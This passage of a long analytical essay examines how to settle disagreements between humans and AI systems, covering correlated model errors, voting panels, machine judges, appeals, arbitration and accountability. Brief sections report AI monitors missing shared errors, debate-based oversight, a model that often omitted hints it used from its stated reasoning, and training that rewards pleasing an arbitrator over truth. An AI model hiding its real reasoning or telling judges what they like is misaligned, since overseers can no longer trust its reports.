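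Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had tested one problem, and they concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, when about 115 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. In 87 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. Many of the programs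 calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three deciding by majority. But much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting was much less useful against the mistake that many programs shared.

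Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot establish independence for systems that must almost never fail. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, a single copy would have to run for about 114,000 years to produce one failure on average. Joint failures of two such systems would be even rarer.

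### Language models that share mistakes

Language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. Improving both machines may therefore make the second one less useful as a check on the first.

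The overlap can be larger in specialised fields. When models answered questions about Colombian law incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

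*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

The nine models came from seven families. They judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The models' average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6.

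If the second machine in the worked example had this average correlation with the first, *q* would be 82%, slightly better than the independent human. The most similar pair in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies but had a correlation of 0.60, which would make *q* about 77%. These models were right only about 70% of the time on a task full of ambiguous sentences, so a clinic or bank should measure the correlation on its own cases.

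Large panels also did badly compared with their best members.

| Task | Models | Majority right | Best single model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, 1st set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Relation between two sentences, 2nd set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better of two chatbot answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

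An organisation without reliable answers to past cases can't know which model is best, but it can at least avoid choosing the worst by using a panel. Agreement within the panel is still weaker evidence than it looks. On the first task in the table, the nine models were wrong in 9% of the cases on which they all agreed. Telling them to reason step by step made the problem slightly worse, raising the average correlation to 0.46.

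Kohli estimates that panels of people were about twice as independent as the models. This comparison is biased towards people, because the study treated the answer most of the 100 people gave as correct, even when it was wrong. It still gives some support for choosing a human tie-breaker when both options are affordable.

### Choosing a machine that fails differently

The obvious remedy is to choose a second machine from another family, but this may achieve little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether the same claims were true. If the models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have a correlation of *r*, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

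*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

With one method of reading the models' internal activity, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But pairing models from different families hardly changed the share of false claims that both accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why. Suppose two machines each err in 10% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong in 4.2% of cases. Replacing one with a less similar machine that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3% if the new machine is equally accurate. But if the new machine errs in 15% of cases, both are wrong in 4.3%, and the organisation gains nothing. It should choose the pair that is least often wrong together.

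That normally requires cases with known answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without them. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72." If both models accept both claims, they have both accepted the same false one. The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. A clinic could therefore use it to reject a pair of machines, but a pair that passed might still share errors.

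A second machine that uses different evidence is probably a better choice than one that merely comes from a different company. For example, Google's mammography system did not use a woman's earlier images, so a second system that used them could be right where Google's was wrong.

### When faulty sensors outvote a sound one

Aircraft often carry three sensors for the same measurement, and a computer rejects any reading that differs from the other two. On 27 November 2008, the computers on XL Airways Germany Flight 888T followed this rule and rejected the only correct reading. The Airbus A320 was on a check flight near Perpignan, France, before its return to Air New Zealand. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering the sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Water entered two of the three sensors and froze during the flight, fixing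 both at almost the same reading, so the computers disregarded the third.

The crew then slowed the aircraft to check that its automatic protection would prevent a stall. The protection depended on the frozen sensors and did not respond. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the sea, killing all seven people on board. The crew's decision to do the check at low altitude also contributed, because it left them little room to recover.

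Majority voting works well when only one sensor fails. If each of three sensors fails on 1 flight in 1,000, independently, at least two fail together on about 3 flights in a million. But if a shared cause, such as a badly done rinse, disables two of them on 1 flight in 10,000, that adds another 100 joint failures per million flights. Almost all joint failures then come from the shared cause, and adding sensors of the same type may not reduce them. Knight and Leveson mention another crash, in which a single vibration affected all three parts of a system with triple backup.

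A disputed diagnosis can go wrong in the same way. If two AI systems have both learned from images in which a certain scanner makes harmless tissue look suspicious, they will outvote the doctor who recognises the problem. The vote also hides the doctor's warning, so an organisation should record outvoted answers and check whether they cluster around one scanner, clinic or type of patient.

### Machines that judge reasons

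A machine judge can consider each side's reasons as well as add a vote. In principle, it could detect that the doctor has cited a blood test missing from the first machine's input. Researchers have mostly studied such judges in disputes between two AI systems. In a *debate*, each system defends a fixed answer and a judge chooses between the two answers.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an alternative in which the two systems try to settle the dispute themselves. The researchers collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI "consultants" disagreed and one was right. In each of up to five rounds, the consultants identified the main point in dispute, read each other's arguments, and kept their own answer or adopted the other's. A weaker AI model then read the exchange and gave the final answer.

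| How the final answer is chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads each consultant's separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge reads the attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |
| Always follow the better consultant | 64.6% |

Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, and debate did about as well as choosing between the two answers at random. The method in the last row did best overall. It uses the consultants' own accuracy on these questions and needs no discussion or judge. The result also depended on the pair of consultants. Resolution reached 67.6% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, where the better consultant reached 64.9%, but only 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, where the better consultant reached 64.4%.

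The judge contributed little. The consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the two weak judges, then adopted their answer at least 99.5% of the time. When the consultants agreed on a wrong answer, a situation Jiang and colleagues call an "agreement trap", the judge hardly ever corrected them. GPT-4o switched answers in 86% of its recorded moves, often from right to wrong, so some disputes probably ended because one side gave way too easily. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than resolution.

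The experiment had no human participants, assumed that both consultants were trying to find the truth, and used models that are now old. It therefore supports letting AI systems exchange reasons before a weak judge decides, but provides little evidence about a dispute between a doctor and a machine. A doctor may be less willing than GPT-4o to abandon her answer, or may give in because the machine argues fluently.

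Machine judges can also favour one side unfairly. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated less accurate models because it marked the mistakes they shared with it as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong when its own answers were wrong. Some judges also overrated models from their own company. A hospital should therefore avoid using a model closely related to the first machine to judge between that machine and a doctor.

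A machine judge may have an advantage over a junior doctor, who may hesitate to overrule a consultant. If the hospital removes names and job titles, the judge has no direct information about rank, though the writing may still offer clues. Other irrelevant details can still influence its decision. In Kohli's test with chatbot answers, all nine models favoured the answer labelled A, despite an instruction to avoid this bias. The hospital can check for this bias by running the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and can send the case to a person if the decision changes.

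### Using two machines to call a human

A disagreement alarm avoids the problem of which machine to believe by leaving the decision to a person. The basic idea is older than modern AI. Knight and Leveson describe how two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red when the results differed. Stopping is reasonable if the crew has a backup or the train can wait.

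Fridman, Ding and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Arguing Machines* and proposed sending disputed cases to a human. They ran two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. The classifiers' first guesses differed on 23.3% of the images. ResNet-50 alone had an error rate of 8.0%, counting an error when the right label was not among its five best guesses. With a human deciding the disputed images, the error rate fell to 2.8%. Sending the same number of randomly chosen images to a human would have reduced it only to 6.2%, so disagreement was a good guide to which images needed attention.

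No humans took part, however. The researchers assumed that a person would label every disputed image correctly. A person who mislabeled 5% of them would raise the final error rate to about 4%, and one who mislabeled 22% would eliminate the gain. The remaining 2.8% error comes from images on which the machines agreed and ResNet-50 was wrong, so better human judgment could not reduce it.

The researchers also compared the steering of Tesla's first-generation Autopilot with that of their own network. When the two differed widely over one second, they predicted that either the driver or Autopilot would end automatic steering within the next five seconds. Their predictions were right 90.4% of the time on a sample split evenly between moments that preceded such a handover and moments that did not. Handovers are rarer in real driving. If only 3 in 100 moments precede one, a 9.6% error rate in both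 directions would make about three quarters of the warnings false. The researchers built the system into a car as a proof of concept, which showed that it could run in real time but not that drivers would respond well to so many warnings.

AI models are now commonly used to check other AI models. Gorbett and colleagues describe language models that grade other models, filter their training data and monitor their behaviour in use. Such checks often treat agreement as a sign that the answer is right, so shared errors pass without review. The researchers trained a detector to find these errors among claims that two models had accepted. Given one shared error and one correct agreement, it ranked the error as riskier 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, this rate fell to between 64% and 66%. The detector could therefore help choose cases for a spot check but could not replace random checks.

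In medicine, the Grampian service described earlier uses a similar alarm, but its AI checks two human readers rather than another machine. De Vries and colleagues simulated a stricter threshold for the alarm and found that the AI would have called for 896 extra reviews instead of 1,345 and still found 10 of the 11 extra cancers. A clinic that uses two machines could similarly ignore small differences between their scores if its records show that such cases rarely turn out to be cancer.

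### An AI between two human readers

The 2026 research on breast screening in England did not test an AI as the arbitrator. Humans did all the arbitrating in the London study by Warren and colleagues, though O'Hare, writing for Imperial College London, describes it as a study of "the use of AI in arbitration" and calls it the first use of AI in this scenario.

In the worked example, using a machine to settle disputes between two independent humans would be as accurate as the hybrid confirmation tree, because both follow the majority of the same three judgments. But using the machine as a tiebreaker requires two human readings for every case, while the tree requires an average of 1.26. A service short of radiologists therefore has more to gain from using AI as the second reader.

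That choice creates more disputes, which makes an AI arbitrator appealing. In a larger companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, replacing a human reader with AI reduced total reader time by 32% but raised arbitration readings from 7,740 to 12,408. A second AI that settled these disputes would have to be independent of the first. Researchers could test this on the London images, because they already know which women later developed cancer.

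They would also need a live trial. O'Hare reports that when the AI read 9,266 current cases in London, it recalled more women than the target allowed. It still recalled more than the human readers did after researchers adjusted its criteria. A second AI could have the same problem with new images, and its votes would then confirm the first one's false alarms.

### Outvoting the only human who looked

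Speed is an advantage of a second machine. In the live London study, the AI completed a reading in an average of 17.7 minutes, compared with 2.08 days for the first human reader. Most of the human reader's time was presumably waiting, since de Vries and colleagues put an average human reading at 59 seconds. The delay matters much more for a patient in an emergency department than for a routine screening result, and a hospital might also reduce it by giving disputed cases priority.

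The main drawback is that the machines can overrule the only human who examined the case. In the worked example, two independent machines outvote the human in 170 of 1,000 cases, and they are right in 162 of them, or 95%. If the machines' errors have a correlation of 0.5, they outvote the human in 215 cases and are right in only 80% of them. The vote looks the same to the patient in both situations, so the hospital has to know how often both machines are wrong on the same case before it can justify overruling the doctor.

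A second human might also notice something neither machine can process, such as an image that belongs to another patient. The hospital can keep some of this protection by letting the doctor block the machines' decision when she identifies a specific fact they did not have. It should also send a random sample of the cases in which the machines outvoted the doctor to a second doctor who does not know the result. If the second doctor often agrees with the first, and later tests show they were right, the second machine is repeating the first machine's mistakes.

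## What appeals, panels and arbitration among people teach

Debevoise & Plimpton, following Eliot, note that societies have developed efficient ways to settle disagreements, and often design procedures to bring them into the open. A losing party can appeal, several judges can hear a case together, and two sides can agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. Whether these methods still work when one side is a machine depends on why they work among people.

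### Appeals as a cheap way to find errors

An appeal lets the losing side ask a higher authority to reconsider a decision. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why a state might prefer appeals to spending the money on better trials or letting the higher court choose which cases to reopen. People who lose often know whether the court made a mistake. If they appeal mainly when it did, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing few cases, whereas better trials raise the cost of every case.

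This works only if people can tell when a decision was wrong and appealing costs the right amount. Call the expected gain from an appeal *G* for someone who lost because of an error and *g* for someone who deserved to lose, and call the cost of appealing *c*. As Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) explains, people appeal after every error, and never otherwise, if

*G* > *c* > *g*.

Suppose an insurer's software refuses to pay for a $2,000 scan, and human reviewers reverse 75% of wrong refusals and 10% of right ones. An appeal is then worth $1,500 to a patient if the refusal was wrong and $200 if it was right. If the paperwork takes $300 worth of each patient's time, only patients with wrong refusals appeal. If an online form reduces that cost to $20, everyone appeals unless the insurer adds a fee of more than $180. If an appeal requires an $1,800 lawyer, nobody appeals without a subsidy.

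No fee or subsidy can separate patients who were wrongly refused from those who were rightly refused if the patients themselves don't know which they are. If 20% of refusals are wrong and no patient can tell which, an appeal is worth the same $460 to each of them, so either all of them appeal or none do. Someone whose loan application a model rejects may be in a similar position, knowing only the decision, whereas a baseball player who challenges a call has at least seen the pitch.

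Edward Schwartz objected that in Shavell's analysis, losers choose whether to appeal, but the set of cases that reach trial is fixed. The objection also applies to decisions made by machines. If people expect a lender's software to reject them, some will not apply, so they will have no decision to appeal.

Many appeals fail even when appellants have lawyers to advise them. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, puts the share in US courts at about three quarters. He proposes letting appellants choose a cheaper preliminary review, in which the court decides whether to hear a full appeal. In his example, a full appeal costs $100,000, a preliminary review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The preliminary review reveals whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. It is worthwhile if the appellant's initial chance of reversal is between about 23% and 69%. Below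 that range the case should end, and above it the case should go straight to a full appeal.

If software could do the preliminary review equally well for $1,000, the range would widen to between about 11% and 89%. AI could therefore be very useful for choosing which appeals people should hear, as long as the screening system does not share the errors of the system that made the decision.

Appeals can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal leads judges to decide better. He argues that this costs little, because a judge who foresees an appeal can prevent it by deciding well. A scoring model has no reputation to protect, so the threat has to affect the people who can change the model. For example, an insurer could charge the department that runs the model for each reversal.

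Chopard, Fain and Roussey (2017) show that appeals do not always make legal decisions more accurate, because they change how much effort the first judge puts in. A bank employee who knows that a colleague will hear any complaint may check the software's answers less carefully.

### Standards of review

Higher courts usually decide questions of law afresh, without deferring to the lower court, which is called *de novo* review. But US appeal courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only for *clear error*, which requires a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake. The standard depends on who was better placed to decide the question. The trial judge watched the witnesses, while appeal judges specialise in law.

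*How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. If the only question is accuracy, such as whether a spot on an X-ray needs a further look, the machine may do better than a person, and a human reviewer should correct only clear errors. If the question is whether a model is unfair or measures the wrong thing, people should consider that question from scratch.

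We can express the standard of review as a confidence threshold. Suppose a reviewer examines a yes-or-no case without relying on the machine's answer, she and the machine err independently, and both types of error are equally bad. She should overturn the machine if her own confidence that it is wrong exceeds the share of appealed cases in which it is right. If the machine is right in half of the appealed cases, she should always follow her own view, which is de novo review. If it is right in 95% of them, she should overturn it only when she is more than 95% sure it is wrong, which is a strict form of clear-error review.

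The machine's accuracy in appealed cases may be far below its overall accuracy. If people can recognise errors, a machine that is right 90% of the time might be right in only 40% of the cases they appeal. A reviewer who deferred to the machine because of its overall accuracy would leave many errors in place.

This reasoning treats the appeal itself as evidence, which courts avoid. Shavell reports that the civil procedure teachers he asked thought it unseemly for a judge to cite the fact of an appeal as a reason for a ruling. Also, if reviewers reverse more readily because most past appeals had merit, people with weaker cases will start to appeal, and an appeal will no longer be good evidence of an error. An organisation that sets its standard this way therefore has to keep measuring how often the machine is right in appealed cases.

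Neither standard fits an appeal that rests on a new fact. Appeal courts normally work from the trial record, but a patient who appeals a machine's decision often supplies information the machine never had. The machine made no judgment about that information for a reviewer to defer to, so the reviewer should rerun the case with it included if the software allows.

### Humans only on appeal

Cohen and colleagues propose that a machine decide every case and that a person review a decision only if somebody affected by it appeals. In tennis, by contrast, a machine reviewed people's calls.

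The main advantage of appeals is lower cost, because experts review only disputed cases. Cohen and colleagues add that people often make decisions worse when they take part from the start, and that appeals give those affected a voice. Appeals can also reveal relevant facts that the model leaves out. For example, a kidney allocation system may reasonably consider the distance between donor and recipient, but a human reviewer might make an exception for Hawaii because it is so far from the mainland.

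Their fertility example shows that this procedure also lets the patients with the most at stake ask for more attention, without the clinic having to identify them. Suppose a machine decides which embryos doctors should implant. Young patients who can afford another round of treatment may be content to accept its decision. An older patient with few eggs left may want an embryologist to look again, because a wrong rejection could mean she never has a child.

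The paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence comparing such designs. It also warns that an appeals process may attract too many or too few appeals. An organisation can discourage weak appeals with fees, penalties or a preliminary review, and encourage strong ones with free assistants or payments to those who win. A flat fee is the crudest of these tools, because it deters a poor person with a strong case more than a rich person with a weak one.

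The procedure is least useful against errors that the people affected cannot see. Cohen and colleagues describe a hospital algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, it recommended fewer resources for them than for equally ill white patients. They suggest pooling appeals so that reviewers can detect this type of bias. But a patient who gets no extra help does not know that someone equally ill received it, so has little reason to appeal. Pooling can reveal a pattern only if patients appeal, so the hospital also has to compare groups of patients itself.

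### Few appeals and many reversals

Insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of US health insurance for older and disabled people, require advance approval for many treatments, and most of their refusals are not appealed. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest figures. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. The last three rows below are calculated from these percentages.

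| Decisions in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million |
| Refused in full or in part | 4.1 million |
| Refusals appealed | about 470,000 |
| Refusals reversed in full or in part | about 380,000 |
| Refusals not appealed | about 3.6 million |

Insurers use AI to review requests, but the figures do not include how many refusals involved it, so they test the appeals procedure rather than the AI.

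Few of these appeals were pointless, but appeals may still have missed most of the errors. If only one in five of the unappealed refusals was wrong, that would be about 730,000 errors, nearly twice as many as appeals corrected. The true share could be higher or lower. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor's original request lacked a document.

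A high success rate on appeal does not show how many errors remain among the refusals nobody appealed. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, patients and suppliers appealed just 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment in 2022, and 64% of those appeals succeeded. For ambulance transport, they appealed 20% of refusals, and 26% of those appeals succeeded. This fits the idea that people appeal only their strongest cases when appeals are rare. But among the large Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest success rate (51%). To find out how many errors remain, someone has to review a random sample of the refusals that were not appealed.

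The low appeal rate also weakens the incentive that appeals give insurers to decide correctly the first time. If patients appeal and win at the average rates, an insurer that wrongly refuses a $1,000 treatment can expect to pay for it only 9% of the time, so it saves more than $900 on average, before administrative costs and any penalty. An insurer that let software refuse requests and had people review only the appeals would have little financial reason to correct software that refused too often.

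This matters more as automated review spreads. In January 2026, the US government began a six-state test of technology such as AI for prior approval of selected services in traditional Medicare.

### The EU's rule on moderation complaints

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve humans in appeals. A platform may let software remove a post or suspend an account, but it must give the user reasons and disclose any use of automation. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. Article 20(6), in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means".

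The duty to give reasons helps meet Shavell's condition, because users who know which rule they supposedly broke can better judge whether the platform was wrong. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. These figures cover initial decisions made by people as well as by software.

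Human review on this scale is affordable. There were about 226,000 complaints a day, so at one minute each, all the platforms together would need about 470 people working eight hours every day. But supervising decisions may involve less than reading each complaint, and the law does not specify how much less. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists a question about how the Commission checks compliance with the ban on purely automated decisions.

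Users can also take a dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision does not bind the platform. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers the year to March 2026. The centre overturned 59% of the nearly 3,000 decisions for which it could examine the content. In more than 7,000 other cases, mostly suspended accounts, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. A default decision may change nothing for the user, and the centre receives complaints from frustrated users every week. An appeal against a machine's decision also needs a record, so an organisation should keep the machine's input, its output and the software version.

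### Panels

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet published what is now called the *jury theorem*. Suppose the members of a panel are equally able, each is more likely than not to be right on a yes-or-no question, and they err independently. The majority is then right more often than any one member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time on a panel of three, 75% on a panel of 11, and 98% on a panel of 101. If each member is right only 40% of the time, larger panels do worse, and the majority on a panel of 101 is right 2% of the time.

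Real panels never fully meet the second condition, but Berger and colleagues require only that errors not be highly correlated. The first condition must hold on the cases the panel actually decides. In the comparison of tie-breakers with advised humans, tie-breakers were right in 71% of disputes where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong. If three such people voted independently, and every dispute within each group were equally hard, the majority would be right in about 80% and 45%, respectively. The panel would resolve about 67% of all disputes correctly instead of 62%, but it would need three tie-breakers per dispute instead of one and would do slightly worse when the AI was wrong.

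Voting before discussion keeps judges from copying one another's errors. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people chose which of three lines matched a fourth. Alone, they almost never made a mistake, but when several actors gave the same wrong answer first, they repeated it 37% of the time. When one of the others answered correctly, they made only about a quarter as many mistakes. Early speakers can have too much influence, so the Mishnah, a Jewish legal text from about 200 CE, has judges in capital cases speak in order of seniority, starting with the least senior.

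Discussion helps most when one member can show the others the answer. In a 1998 experiment by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students who worked alone solved a logic puzzle, compared with 75% of groups. A doctor who notices that a scan belongs to another patient needs a chance to tell the panel, because in a vote her discovery would count no more than a guess.

A panel can get both benefits by voting, discussing the case and voting again. If one member is a machine, the others should record their first votes before seeing its answer. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people judged legal cases from testimony. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its answer were more accurate than those who saw it first. When it was right, seeing its answer first gave no significant advantage in the larger experiment. A language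 model should also answer before it reads the others' views, since GPT-4 tended to repeat physicians' diagnoses after seeing them.

When judges still disagree after discussion, the minority often publishes a dissent. The dissent does not change the result, but it pushes the majority to answer the best opposing argument and preserves that argument for a later court. The losing side also learns that a qualified person found merit in its case.

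A procedure in which the machine prevails could use dissents in the same way. In the earlier example of an 80% accurate human and a 90% accurate machine, the machine is wrong in 31% of the cases where the human disagreed, but in only 3% where the human agreed. If an insurer told patients whether its own doctor had disagreed with the software, and why, this would help patients who were wrongly refused to recognise the mistake. The insurer might not want to disclose this, because more patients would then appeal.

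### Arbitration

In labour and commercial disputes, an arbitrator is an outsider whose decision binds both sides. Suppose a baseball player and his team disagree about his salary, and the arbitrator always awards the midpoint of their two proposals. Every extra dollar the player demands then brings him 50 cents, so he always gains by demanding more, and the team likewise saves money by offering less.

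Real arbitrators are less mechanical than a rule that splits the difference. Orley Ashenfelter and David Bloom studied police pay disputes in New Jersey and concluded in 1984 that arbitrators applied much the same standards whether or not they were free to compromise. But the two sides still have a reason to exaggerate if they expect the arbitrator to split the difference.

Final-offer arbitration, which Major League Baseball has used for salaries since 1974, requires the arbitrator to choose one side's proposal unchanged. An arbitrator with her own idea of a fair salary will choose the proposal closer to it, so a higher demand brings the player more if he wins but makes him less likely to win.

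This limits exaggeration without removing it. Suppose both sides expect the arbitrator's idea of a fair salary to follow a bell curve centered on $5 million, with a standard deviation of $400,000. If neither side minds risk, the two effects balance when the proposals are about 2.5 standard deviations apart, at $4.5 million and $5.5 million. The proposals move closer together as the arbitrator becomes more predictable. If both sides could calculate a software arbitrator's result in advance, their proposals would be almost the same, though they might then start exaggerating the facts they entered.

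The incentives change when one party is a machine. An essay-scoring system gains nothing by winning, so it has no reason to exaggerate. The human rater may have one, as in the earlier example where she favoured a 4 and the machine gave a 3. If a second rater who also favours a 4 has to choose between the two scores instead of averaging them, that rater will pick an honest 4 over the machine's 3, but will pick the 3 over an exaggerated 6. Final-offer rules can therefore keep the human honest even though the machine is not bargaining.

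Training can give a machine the incentives of a party to the dispute. If a developer rewards a language model whenever an arbitrator picks its answer, the model will learn to give answers that arbitrators like, whether or not they are true. An AI agent that negotiates for an insurer represents one side from the start.

Arbitration is a poor model for most medical disagreements. An arbitrator who must choose between two wrong diagnoses cannot order the right treatment. Courts also rarely reopen an arbitrator's award. That is reasonable for two companies that agreed in advance to accept some errors in return for a quick decision, but patients and loan applicants have usually made no such agreement.

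### Where the comparison breaks down

A faulty model at a national insurer can repeat one mistake for every customer who fits the pattern, whereas a judge who misreads a law affects the people in her own court. If the model wrongly refused treatment to 5,000 people, and they appealed and won at the Medicare Advantage rates, about 460 would get their treatment and about 4,500 would not. Cohen and colleagues suggest sending similar appeals to one specialised team, which would be more likely to notice the pattern. The team should then search for other refusals with the same cause and reopen them without waiting for an appeal.

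Appeal courts also rely on the reasons a judge gives, but a machine's stated reasons may not be what produced its output. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put hints about the answers in questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model. When the model used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. People also give reasons that are not their real ones, but a reviewer can change one fact in a machine's input and run the case again, which nobody can do with a judge who remembers the case. An appeal against a machine should therefore test its reasons this way, instead of only checking whether they sound convincing.

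Finally, a successful appeal can correct the system that made a decision as well as the decision itself. A higher court's ruling guides other judges, who may misunderstand or resist it, while a developer can change every copy of a model at once. But the change can make the model worse, because people rarely appeal against mistakes in their favour. An insurer that retrained its software only on successful appeals would teach it to approve more requests, whether or not they deserved approval.

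The Digital Services Act partly avoids this bias by letting users complain both when a platform removes their posts and when it leaves up posts they have reported. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 52% of the removals it could examine and 63% of the decisions to leave content up. Medicare Advantage patients have no reason to complain about the 48.7 million requests that insurers approved in full, so an insurer that wants balanced training data must review a sample of them itself.

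## Who answers for the outcome

After an insurer reverses a wrong refusal, the patient may still want to know why the mistake happened and who will pay for the harm. Accountability can mean that someone can *explain* a decision, that someone *pays* or faces a sanction if it was wrong, or that the person affected can *contest* it. An organisation can provide one without the others. A bank may let a rejected applicant complain to a clerk who doesn't know how the software calculated the score, and a hospital's insurer may compensate a patient without anyone finding out what went wrong.

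| Procedure | Who can explain the outcome | Who is likely to pay | How the affected person can contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human prevails | The person who decided, though often not why the machine disagreed | That person or their employer | Ask another person; the machine's output is useful evidence if the organisation discloses it |
| Machine prevails | Often nobody, beyond describing how the system works in general | The organisation, perhaps the developer | Needs the machine's input and someone with the power to reverse it |
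| Predetermined compromise | Anyone can state the rule, but each answer behind it still needs explaining | The organisation that adopted the rule | Challenge either answer or the rule itself |
| Second human decides | The second human, who can also explain why one side lost | Either human or their employer | Cite the judgment that lost |
| Second machine decides | Often nobody, unless the first human agreed with the outcome | The organisation; two developers may blame each other | Hardest if the machines outvoted the only human |

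Decisions are easier to explain under human procedures, but only if the people involved record their reasons. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm in a few seconds and writes nothing down may be unable to explain the decision two years later.

### The rule of disagreement

The accuracy of second opinions is one reason to use them. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, give a different one, which is that they keep a responsible person behind every diagnosis. Under their *rule of disagreement*, a physician whose diagnosis an AI system contradicts must get a second opinion from another physician. If the AI agrees, nobody else has to look. The argument has five steps:

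1. Agreement settles the matter. A physician whose diagnosis a second opinion confirms has no reason to think she is mistaken, even if both are in fact wrong.
2. Disagreement puts a burden of justification on her. She is responsible for the final diagnosis, so she may not dismiss a qualified second opinion without a reason.
3. Two physicians can meet this burden by exchanging reasons. One may persuade the other, or they may decide that they need more tests.
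4. A physician cannot do this with an AI. She can neither persuade it nor find out why it disagrees, so she can't responsibly adopt its diagnosis or reject it.
5. A second physician can give reasons and take responsibility, so the burden can be met by consulting one.

Kempt and Nagel doubted that tools for explaining an AI's output would solve the problem with the machine in the fourth step. Such tools show which features of the data influenced the result but leave the physician to read reasons into them. Adjusting the system until its answer looks sensible would be worse, because she would only be confirming her own view.

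They compare the AI to a colleague who gives a dissenting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the physician could not simply adopt that diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This argument is not very convincing. If the colleague was usually right, the physician could reasonably adopt the diagnosis and answer for it herself, though she could no longer ask the colleague questions.

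The fourth step is also weaker now than it was in 2021, because current language models, unlike the image classifiers of that time, can give reasons and respond to objections. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, so talking with it is still a weaker check than talking with a colleague. Kempt and Nagel also make an exception to the rule for places without doctors, where they think the need for care outweighs concerns about responsibility.

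A physician could avoid the burden by looking at the AI's diagnosis first and fitting her own to it. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel suggest appealing to professional ethics and having the system respond only after she has given a diagnosis. Delaying the system's response is probably more dependable than the appeal, because a busy doctor would save time by looking first and nobody else would notice.

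### Whether agreement needs a reason too

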